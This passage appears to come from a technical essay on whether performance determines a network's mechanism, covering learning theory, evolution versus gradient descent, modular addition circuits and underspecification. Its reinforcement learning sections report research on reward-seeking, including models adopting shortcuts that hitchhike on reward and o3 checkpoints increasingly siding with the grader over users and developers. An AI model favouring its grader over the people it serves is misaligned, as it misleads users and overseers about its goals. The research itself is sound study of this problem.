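There is also experimental support. As networks train, estimates of λ jump at particular moments, when new internal structure forms. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the theory only near the parameters that training has reached, so it doesn't need to assume that the whole run is Bayesian. But a match between theory and training can depend on which runs researchers include. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), a Bayesian theory agreed with training by Adam because the researchers excluded runs that got stuck at worse solutions.

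Even for a Bayesian learner, a small λ need not mean a simple function in the ordinary sense. Suppose a model outputs (1 − a²) times some jagged function of its input. At a = 0 it outputs the jagged function, and at a = 1 it always outputs zero. An error of 0.1 in a changes the output by 1 per cent of the jagged function in the first case, but by about 20 per cent in the second. The parameter a can therefore be set less precisely for the jagged function, which has a λ of ¼, than for the constant zero, which has a λ of ½. Ordinary networks are not designed this way, and in practice a small λ may well go with simplicity, but that link does not follow from the free energy formula.

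### Whether these biases produce minimal memories

Corollary 5 of *What Capable Agents Must Know* requires a minimal memory, one that makes only the distinctions that clear bets require. Suppose a vacuum cleaner's network multiplies an irrelevant signal, such as whether the hall light was on, by a weight a when storing it, and multiplies the stored value by b when betting. The light then shifts the bet by ab, which adds (ab)² to the loss. Training can remove this added loss by bringing a to zero, so the network no longer stores the signal, or by bringing b to zero, so the network stores the signal but doesn't use it. The memory is minimal only if a is zero.

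In this example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² constant. If training starts at a = 1 and b = 0.5, it ends at a = 0.87 and b = 0, and the machine keeps storing the signal. If the starting values are swapped, the machine stops storing the signal. Neither volume nor λ favours the minimal memory. The loss is symmetric in a and b, so solutions that ignore the signal take up as much space as those that do not store it, and λ is ½ for both.

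A preference for large margins comes closer, because the smallest parameters that achieve a given margin have no useless weights. But gradient descent approaches that solution by increasing the useful weights. A weight that no longer affects the loss keeps its value and shrinks only relative to the others, so the memory still depends on whether the light was on.

Weight decay would shrink both a and b. In his thesis, Mingard studied a simplified network in which each architecture corresponds to a type of logical formula, and found that weight decay favoured the shortest formula and significantly improved generalization. Weight decay is the closest of these biases to minimality, but engineers have to add it to the loss, and it penalizes large parameters rather than unnecessary distinctions. For example, if the vacuum cleaner receives a recording of its whole journey with every input, it keeps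 every detail without needing any weights to store it.

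## Evolution and gradient descent compared

Natural selection acts only on survival and reproduction, yet it led to brains that build maps. Rats, for example, have brain cells that track where they are in a room. This is limited evidence that training networks for performance will produce world models in them too, because gradient descent works differently from natural selection. In natural selection, individuals differ, pass many of their differences on to their offspring, and leave different numbers of offspring, so some variants become more common. Ordinary gradient descent has no rival individuals and no offspring.

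A theorem about every agent with low regret applies whether evolution or gradient descent produced the agent. Such theorems don't determine which solution a process reaches when several perform equally well, so comparing the two processes matters for that question.

### Where the two processes differ

Evolution works on a population, whereas gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters. In species that reproduce sexually, each generation combines genes in new ways, so a gene does better if it works well with many different genes. This favours parts that function independently. Each weight in a network is always trained with the same other weights, so it can depend on their exact values. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units, removes some of this dependence. Because mutations keep arising in a population, a lineage in which most mutations are harmless also leaves more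 healthy descendants than an equally fit lineage in which most are damaging. Gradient descent does not favour this kind of robustness, except where noise in training happens to expose a fragile solution.

Evolution and gradient descent also get different feedback. Suppose a manufacturer lets a hundred varied vacuum cleaners work for a year, then bases next year's machines on the ten that cleaned the most floor. The yearly total doesn't show which habits helped. A trick that works in a single hallway hardly changes the total, so this selection mostly favours habits that help often, along with any useless habits the winners happen to have. Gradient descent gets a separate correction from each training example and applies it directly to the weights that contributed to the error. It can therefore store the answer to one odd example, such as Feldman's owl seen from behind, much more easily.

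Mutations are random, and in a large network nearly all random changes are close to useless. With a million parameters, a random step typically moves only about a thousandth of its length along the gradient. Gradient descent computes that direction and moves every parameter at once, which tends to spread each improvement over many weights. But evolution can make changes that following a gradient would not, such as duplicating a gene and then modifying the copy, which reuses one design in several places.

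The last difference is the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold about 6 billion bits, while a human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. That is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per connection, so genes can't specify each connection and must instead specify rules of growth and learning that apply repeatedly. The genome's limited capacity is a natural version of the size limit that Altair hoped would exclude lookup tables. Gradient descent sets each weight directly and has no such limit.

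All four differences should make evolved systems more modular than trained ones, with more reuse of parts, but none guarantees a tidy design. In a giraffe, for example, a nerve from the brain to the larynx runs down the neck, loops round an artery near the heart and runs back up.

### What small mutations share with gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) prove in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the simplest form of evolution follows the gradient without computing it. Their procedure uses a single network, adds a small random number to every parameter, and compares the loss before and after. It keeps the change if the loss has not risen, and keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU) if the loss has risen by ΔU, where β sets how strict the test is.

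The loss is again x², with x = 10, β = 1 and mutations that add or subtract 0.01 with equal probability. A move to 9.99 lowers the loss, so it always stays. A move to 10.01 raises the loss by 0.2, so it stays 82 per cent of the time. On average, x falls by about 0.0009 per mutation. Each mutation looks almost random, but over many thousands of them x moves towards 0. For mutations drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average change approaches a gradient descent step with a learning rate of βσ²/2 as σ shrinks, and individual mutations add noise around that average. If the test rejects every harmful mutation, the average change still points downhill, but its size no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

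The proof covers any architecture and any loss, so an argument about natural selection should also apply to gradient descent if it relies only on gradual improvement through small changes. Whitelam and colleagues say the match does not extend to more complicated evolutionary schemes, in which populations of networks interact or mutations alter the wiring.

Even a single mutating network can reach a different solution from gradient descent. With the loss (a + b − 10)², gradient descent from (0, 0) stops near (5, 5). Under mutation, a and b approach the line a + b = 10 and then keep wandering along it, because selection always keeps changes that preserve the sum. If the parameters are confined to a fixed range, a long run visits solutions roughly in proportion to the volume they occupy. Random mutation therefore makes the result depend more on volume, and less on the starting point, than it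 does in noiseless gradient descent.

Biology also seems to have a volume bias. In *Symmetry and Simplicity Spontaneously Emerge from the Algorithmic Nature of Evolution* (2022), Johnston, Dingle and colleagues argued that random mutations produce simple, symmetric forms far more often than complex ones because many more genotypes lead to the simple forms. They found this pattern in protein clusters and folded RNA. Symmetric shapes also dominated in their simulations of self-assembling tiles when fitness depended only on size.

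This resembles the bias that Mingard and colleagues found in neural networks. Both concern the finished form, not the internal arrangement that produces it.

### Selection among agents or among computations

Alex Turner's essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) objects to treating training as a choice among finished agents. It argues that in reinforcement learning, where rewards follow good actions, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the resulting agent need not have reward as its goal. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) repeats Turner's example of a robot that is rewarded for tidying. The robot might end up with a computation that contains no reference to reward but makes it grab any trash near the centre of its view.

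Training edits one unfinished robot, rather than picking the top scorers from a thousand finished robots with different goals. The robot's existing habits determine what it experiences next. If it never tries a strategy, training can't reward that strategy, however well it would have done. So training won't necessarily produce an ideal reward-seeker, even though one would score highest. Similarly, a complete world model may be best, but gradient descent will build one only if the partial versions along the way also help.

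Natural selection also depends on useful intermediate steps, so this last point doesn't distinguish it from gradient descent. Quintin Pope's *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) points out that evolution selected genomes, which set up the brain's learning rules and innate drives, whereas what a person knows comes mostly from learning within a lifetime. Pope concludes that training a network is more like a person's learning than like human evolution. The rat's map fits this view well, since the rat forms it after exploring the room. The map shows what evolution and learning can do together. One reply is that the analogy with a lifetime's learning is also loose, because an untrained network starts from random weights, without the drives and learning rules that evolution gave the rat.

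Others keep the idea of selection but apply it to computations. Betley quotes a "behavioral selection model" in which a cognitive pattern is any computation that influences an AI's actions, and its influence is how much the actions depend on it. Training then selects patterns by raising or lowering their influence. This model accommodates Turner's point but also allows for reward-seeking, since a computation that works out how to get rewards will often precede them. However, genes mostly pass unchanged from parent to child, whereas gradient descent can rewrite a computation while strengthening it, so a pattern may not stay the same long enough for its influence to have a clear history.

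### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared a network that people bred with one that gradient descent trained to do exactly the same thing. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked one or more of 15 images as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT produced the next generation. NEAT starts with small networks, mutates their weights and occasionally adds neurons and connections.

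Each network produces one picture. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. The picture shows the network's output for every input, so two networks that produce the same picture behave the same way. Each neuron's activations also form a picture, so researchers can see how the network builds up the image.

Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and rewrote it in regular layers without changing what it computed. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by SGD to match the skull pixel by pixel. The new skull looked identical to the old one. (The rewriting was necessary, because SGD failed to reproduce the image with the original irregular wiring.)

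In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Its neurons produce only 24 distinct pictures, some of which correspond to the outline, eyes, nose or mouth. The network trained by gradient descent computes the two halves as a patchwork of unrelated patterns, and the halves match only at the output.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, and the picture usually remained a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits information about one thing into disconnected pieces, and entangled, because pieces that should be independent interfere with each other. They saw the same contrast in two other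 Picbreeder images, with ReLU units, and when they changed many weights together in random directions.

This is a very clear case of identical behaviour with different mechanisms. It is much weaker evidence about evolution and gradient descent in general, because the two networks' histories also differed in other ways.

In Picbreeder, the parents were chosen by people, who like symmetry and were not aiming for a skull. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry arose between steps 20 and 36, and a face-like pattern came before anything resembling a skull, so the later networks inherited both. SGD had the finished skull as its target from the first step. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that helps to separate these factors. When NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people selecting the parents, its networks had more neurons and connections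 than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target did more damage than gradient descent, although a larger network is only indirect evidence of a fractured one.

Testing the networks by changing their weights also favors the Picbreeder network. Visitors to Picbreeder were nearly always looking at mutants, and a line whose mutants were mostly noise would have had little chance of further descendants. The SGD network was under no such pressure in training because it only had to draw one skull with one exact set of weights.

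Both networks were tiny, and training on a single picture does little to make a network learn that skulls are symmetric. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training one network to draw many different skulls might unify its representation, but they did not try it. They also hypothesize that large language models may be fractured too.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested some of these explanations by keeping Picbreeder's sparse wiring, randomizing the remaining weights and training them by gradient descent. Some of the resulting features were symmetric and easy to interpret, but training never recovered the original solution. The wiring therefore accounts for part of the difference. The researchers also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others, which cut one network from 5,477 weights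 to 343. The remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetric patterns. Three standard pruning methods did not have this effect when they reduced networks to the same size, and the new method worked best at a particular depth for each image.

Do, Shah and colleagues scored the networks by changing each weight slightly and asking a vision-language model, which handles images and text, whether the picture still showed the same object. The score is the proportion of weights that passed this test. A weight that barely affects the picture would pass as easily as one that neatly opens the mouth, so the score measures robustness more directly than organization.

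*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, rather than people, picked the parents. In one network that drew a skull, changing weights altered the picture fairly smoothly, and it mostly still looked like a skull. But changing a single weight never neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. Breeding without a fixed target may be enough for some robustness, while a tidy division into features may need human taste or more time, but it is hard to tell from one skull. Two other follow-ups, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), also take their examples of well-organized networks from Picbreeder, so the evidence still comes largely from one unusual website.

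### Reinforcement learning as a middle case

Reinforcement learning of language models looks more like natural selection than ordinary training does. In a common version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The answers vary and compete, as organisms do, but they all come from the same weights, and gradient descent still updates those weights.

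An equation that George Price published in 1970 for natural selection also describes this process, as Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. The change in the trait's average level is then

Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs).

The first term, selection, is the covariance between an answer's trait value and the factor by which training multiplies its probability. It is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability. The second term, transmission, covers changes in the trait of a given answer. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and a training step multiplies the probability of each polite answer by 1.1 and that of each remaining answer by 0.9. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of polite answers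 rises from 50 to 55 per cent.

If polite answers happen to be correct more often, training will reinforce politeness along with correctness, even if the grader doesn't score politeness. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it to Dmitry Belyaev's foxes. Belyaev bred them only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

In one experiment, a small language model was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic with a suggested answer in the prompt. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the suggestion was right 75 or 90 per cent of the time, two of the three runs at each level produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 50 per cent, one of the three runs did. No model came to depend on the suggestion when it was right 25 per cent of the time or less, or when it was absent. Always following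 suggestions that are right 75 per cent of the time gives 75 per cent correct answers, whereas the model trained without suggestions learned to get 99 per cent right. Under the same reward rule, reinforcement made this mediocre shortcut dominant in some runs but not others.

The Price equation closely matched these changes, which is good evidence that the researchers estimated its terms accurately. But the equation is an identity and would hold for almost any process that shifts probabilities. It accounts for a change once both versions of the model exist, and does not predict the next change.

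It also separates changes in behaviour from changes in mechanism. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues froze a model up to and including its twelfth layer and tracked features in that layer's activations. A given text therefore always produced the same features, so the transmission term was zero and training could change only which texts the model wrote. Selection alone predicted how the features' average levels changed, with a correlation of 0.98. In an ordinary run, gradient descent also changes how the network processes a given text, and selection among answers does not describe that change.

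*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for explaining why traits spread by measuring the different training pressures that act on them. The paper tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

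Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts at tasks. If they all take place in one environment, a habit that works only there can receive rewards on every attempt, just as reward-seeking can, and whichever is more common at the start has an advantage. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local habit can receive rewards on only 100 attempts, while reward-seeking still can on all 10,000. *Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model of this competition, finds that reward-seeking can win even from a very low starting probability if training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at first, the more diversity it needs. The starting point matters because a model can be rewarded only for what it tries, and Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls the result "rich-get-richer dynamics".

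In the selection theorems, variety similarly forces a competent agent's choices to reflect more of its environment. In reinforcement learning, the grader is one of the few things that all tasks share, so varied training may favour modelling the grader as well as the world.

It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a network uses such a model. If a coding assistant learns that the grader likes a certain style of code and starts writing in that style, it may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) separates these explanations by training a model on made-up documents to believe that the grader wants one thing and its users or developers want another. In tests on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run without safety training,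 the later versions sided with the grader more often.

Turner's argument allows for this result, since it denies only that reward must become an agent's goal. But the result still counts against assuming that reward only strengthens habits that make no reference to it. It is also more direct evidence about the mechanism than a high score would be, because the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and its behaviour changed accordingly. By that test, o3 used a model of its grader and relied on it more as training went on.

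## Experiments in which equal performance hides different mechanisms

The bred and trained skull networks drew the same picture by different mechanisms, but their histories differed in so many ways that it is hard to tell why the mechanisms differed. Modular addition, which the grokking experiments also used, allows a better-controlled comparison. With a modulus of 12, for example, 8 + 6 gives 2, the remainder after dividing 14 by 12. Researchers know every right answer, so they can select networks that make no mistakes and compare how they work.

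### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two algorithms that trained networks use for modular addition. The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, places the numbers on a circle like the hours on a clock face and adds their angles. With a modulus of 12, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. These angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

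The network represents each position by its coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, and has to work out the coordinates of the sum:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.

The coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6, so the formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the position of 2. The network then scores each possible answer by how closely that answer's direction matches this point. The formulas multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can do this multiplication with attention, which multiplies the information from each token by a weight that depends on the tokens.

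The Pizza algorithm starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which only requires addition. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°, while the midpoint of 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, is at 30°, on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on a single line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do this with absolute values, which are the same for opposite points and easy to compute with ReLU units.

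The method fails when two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues used a modulus of 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still give a weak signal. Networks get around this by using several circles with different frequencies. On a circle with frequency 17, each number is 17 places further round than the one before, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

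When the researchers reduced a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 33 per cent, and it failed completely for certain differences between the two inputs. With three circles, its accuracy was 91 per cent. A Clock network with three circles got every answer right, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

To find out what determines the algorithm, Zhong and colleagues varied how much attention could depend on the inputs, from not at all to as much as in an ordinary transformer. Among networks that used circles and made no mistakes on held-out sums, the Pizza algorithm dominated when attention was mostly fixed, and the Clock algorithm dominated when it was mostly input-dependent. The switch was sharp, and in wider networks it happened at a higher level of input dependence. They suggest that extra width helps the layers that perform the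 Pizza computation more than it helps attention. They also report that changing the random initialization can change the algorithm, and that some networks may run a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another.

Only 34 per cent of their accurate one-layer networks passed the test for circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve, and the researchers left those algorithms for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes circular structure as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The test may explain part of the disagreement. It required the four main directions in a network's representation of the numbers to match pure waves almost perfectly, so a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction would fail.

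### The same algorithm at a coarser level

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem splits a problem with modulus 12 into two easier ones, with moduli 3 and 4. For example, 8 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and also when divided by 4. Of the numbers from 0 to 11, 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave 2 when divided by 3, while 2, 6 and 10 leave 2 when divided by 4. Only 2 is in both groups, so it is the answer.

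A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split like this. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks instead use groups of numbers close together on a circle. Each circle narrows the answer to one such group, and the groups overlap at a single number.

One of Zhong and colleagues' networks relied on circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Suppose the right answer is 10, and a candidate's score on each circle is the cosine of the angle between it and 10, with scores added across circles. On the circle with frequency 17, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours, the candidates 3 and 17, score 0.99. Adding the circle with frequency 3 rules those out, but 31 and 48 now score 1.86, close to the right answer's 2. With all three circles, the right answer scores 3 and no wrong answer scores more than 1.94.

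McCracken and colleagues prove that if each neuron in a network follows a wave of a single frequency, a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to score the right answer well above the others. The number of frequencies they found in trained networks grew at about that rate. Waves closely fitted the first-layer neurons in networks of one to four layers, with and without attention. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that produced the exact groups described in the theorem.

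In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, dispute that the two algorithms differ even at the finer level. They looked at all the first-layer neurons that shared a frequency. In the original Clock network, the inputs to these neurons formed the same disc of midpoints as in the Pizza network. Hundreds of newly trained networks of each type gave nearly identical results. A network that received its two numbers side by side, neither added together nor passed through attention, formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which becomes the disc when the two positions are added. They conclude that a pure Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

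The shared disc is strong evidence that the first layer of both networks starts from much the same information. But the disc describes only one stage of the computation, and the two original networks still responded differently when Zhong and colleagues removed circles.

Whether good performance at modular addition determines a network's mechanism therefore depends on the level of description. The frequencies a network uses vary from run to run, and the choice between Clock and Pizza is in dispute, but the approximate Chinese remainder procedure appears in every architecture that McCracken and colleagues tested. This description is coarse, but it doesn't fit every accurate network, as "it adds the numbers and keeps the remainder" does. It excludes a table of all 3,481 answers for modulus 59, which would not use overlapping groups. The coarse description is enough to tell whether a network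 has found a rule, but predicting which sums will fail after an edit to the network requires a finer one.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared versions of Pythia-14M, a small language model, trained on the same text in the same order from different initial parameters. Their ability to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words developed in much the same way, but the attention components most involved were in different layers. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same large-scale structure in four training runs, but some details developed differently.

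### A theorem that predicts the frequencies

Performance alone doesn't determine the mechanism, but a theorem can narrow the possibilities by also assuming something about what training favours. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) assume that training reaches the largest possible classification margin for a given size of the parameters. They study addition modulo a prime p in a network with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) units, each of which squares its input. They prove that in every network with the largest margin, each active unit's weights follow waves of a single frequency, and the network as a whole uses every frequency.

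Each unit has three lists of weights, one for the first number, one for the second and one for the output. Any such list is a sum of waves. Morwani and colleagues show that a frequency's contribution to the average margin is proportional to the product of its strengths in the three lists, while its contribution to parameter size depends on the squares of those strengths. Suppose a unit has a strength of 1 in each list at a single frequency, which contributes 1 to the margin. If the unit divides the same parameter size evenly between two frequencies, each has a strength of about 0.71 in each list and contributes the cube of that, about 0.35, for a total of about 0.71. For a given parameter size, a unit therefore adds the most to the average margin when it uses a single frequency.

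The network as a whole needs all the frequencies because the margin depends on the best-scoring wrong answer. In the example with three circles, the right answer led by 1.06, or 0.35 per circle. With all 29 frequencies available for modulus 59, the waves nearly cancel at every wrong answer, leaving a score of −0.5. The right answer scores 29, so it leads by 29.5, or just over 1 per circle.

Performance could not have determined this structure, because Morwani and colleagues construct a network that also gets every sum right but whose weights mix many frequencies. That network has a smaller margin. When they trained networks of the type in the theorem, with a matching penalty on parameter size, the margin approached the theoretical maximum and almost every unit used a single frequency. In an ordinary ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, a unit's main frequency typically accounted for about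 90 per cent of its weights' power.

The theorem describes the best solution, not the path that gradient descent takes, so these experiments are essential to the case. It also assumes that the training data include every possible sum. Units with roughly one frequency each appear in many other networks, but the theorem's conclusion that the network uses every frequency carries over much less well. McCracken and colleagues found that adding layers, or letting the network learn its own representation of the numbers, reduces the number of frequencies from all of them to a handful, and they do not know why. A bias towards large margins can thus predict a good deal of structure in a simple network, but part of the prediction fails when even one layer is added.

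### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

All these comparisons assume that researchers can tell which mechanism a network has. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation of certain kinds. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

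The researchers tried both of the usual approaches. One is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers when everything else is removed, and then interpret each of its neurons as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. The other is to start with an algorithm and look for its intermediate values in the network. For XOR, the algorithm might check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are 1, or it might check for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers overwrite some neurons with the values they would have for another input, and see whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

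Each approach has to settle where the mechanism is and what it computes. None of the four answers was unique:

| What the explanation has to settle | Explanations that passed perfectly |
|---|---|
| Which circuit computes XOR | 85 circuits |
| What the neurons in a circuit compute | about 536 interpretations per circuit |
| Which algorithm the network follows | both of the two algorithms tested |
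| Where the algorithm's intermediate values are | 159 locations for the two algorithms together |

The circuits and their interpretations alone give more than 45,000 explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they left out the denser circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

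This does not mean that the XOR network has 45,000 mechanisms, since its weights are fixed and it does one series of multiplications and additions for any input. Much of the variety comes from the criteria. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has a value of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we set the threshold between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if we set it between 1 and 2. Both interpretations fit, but the neuron is counting, which a search restricted to logic gates cannot find. Similarly, the whole network may not rely on a circuit that can compute the answer alone. Some of the variety may be real, since a network can contain two parts that each compute the answer.

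Méloux and colleagues' experiment is therefore much better evidence of weak criteria than of many mechanisms. This doesn't apply to Zhong and colleagues' comparison, in which separate networks responded differently to the same intervention. Méloux and colleagues' result still matters for any theorem that concludes that a network implements a certain algorithm, because that conclusion is weaker than it sounds if rival algorithms also pass the test for "implements". Overwriting the vacuum cleaner's stored position has the same limitation, since another description of the same activations might predict its turn equally well.

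Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if each of them predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. For those who want a single explanation, they propose stricter criteria, such as requiring it to cover every part of the network or include a justification for any parts it leaves out. Choosing the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations as the number of gates rose to four, after which there was no clear change. Varied tasks have a similar effect in the selection theorems, but in this experiment they reduced the number of ways to interpret a network.

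### Differences that appear on new inputs

Different mechanisms can also produce visibly different behaviour when the inputs no longer resemble the training data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT, training it further to judge whether one sentence implies another. They did this 100 times, starting from the same copy of BERT and varying only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

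The researchers then used sentence pairs designed to expose the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the shortcut gives "yes". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent across runs. But no run scored above 4 per cent when the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", and the second reversed who helped whom. The training method therefore led to some mistakes in every run, while others depended on chance.

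McCoy and colleagues suggested that training could end in many different local minima, where any small change increases the loss, and that nothing in the training method favoured one over another. Later work supports part of this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the runs that relied on the shortcut were in separate basins of the loss from those that did not.

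The runs' ordinary scores may have been even closer than they appeared. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on another language task. For the smaller size, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but the estimated standard deviation on an unlimited test set was only 0.21, so most of the apparent difference between runs came from the particular test examples. For the larger size, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so the differences were mostly real.

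D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training method is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution. They distinguish this from the case where using a misleading clue, such as a surgeon's ink marks beside a skin cancer, improves performance on the training distribution. In that case, every well-trained model should make the same mistake. With underspecification, a model that would work in a new setting may be among the best on the training distribution, but nothing ensures that training produces it.

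One of their examples is an epidemic model with two parameters, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average duration D of an infection. Early on, the number of cases grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2 days, so both versions fit the early cases equally well. But under the standard equations, 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, and less than 5 per cent in the second. In their simulations, gradient descent produced different forecasts depending on the initial value of D.

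They found the same problem in real data. They built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using different variants to represent groups of closely related ones. The models did about equally well on people from the mainly British population they were fitted to. A model's performance there was only weakly related to its performance on other people, with a rank correlation of 0.135. They also reported underspecification in deep networks for images, medical scans, language and health records. A theorem that assumes only good performance on the training distribution can't rule out any of these models, however differently they behave elsewhere.

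More varied data can narrow the range of mechanisms that training produces. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on tasks where certain tokens tended to play certain roles, then tested them with the associations reversed. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed this test when the association was strongest, but models with a larger vocabulary passed however strong it was. Model size may matter too. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained from different random seeds grew more alike in their predictions late in training, while smaller models did not. Because they compared predictions, the models could still be using different mechanisms.

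*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that such differences lie in the mechanism. Yang and Park trained 278 small transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving any coordinates. The runs differed only in their random initialization and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5 per cent of each other. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each training question used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. On questions that mixed the two, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Networks with a lower loss before fine-tuning tended to do somewhat better, but only 2 of the 27 with the lowest losses were among the 15 best.

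To find the cause, Yang and Park trained two of the poor networks to match the internal activations of one of the best. After fine-tuning, the two scored 28 and 27 per cent on mixed questions. Training them to match the good network's outputs left accuracy at about 7 per cent, even though their predictions came to agree more closely with the good network's. They repeated the transfer in Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters. Copying a strong run's activations raised a weak run's accuracy on questions that need two steps of reasoning to 40 per cent, against 26 per cent when the weak run copied its own. The transfer worked only from the later layers.

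## Experiments on sequence predictors whose ideal internal state is known

For some sequence-prediction tasks, theory specifies both the best predictions and the information about the past that an ideal predictor needs, so researchers can look for that information in a trained network. This test is more direct than those available for modular addition, where researchers know every right answer but still disagree about how networks reach it.

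The sequences in these tests come from hidden Markov processes. Each process moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token with each move, and the probabilities depend only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

### Updating a belief

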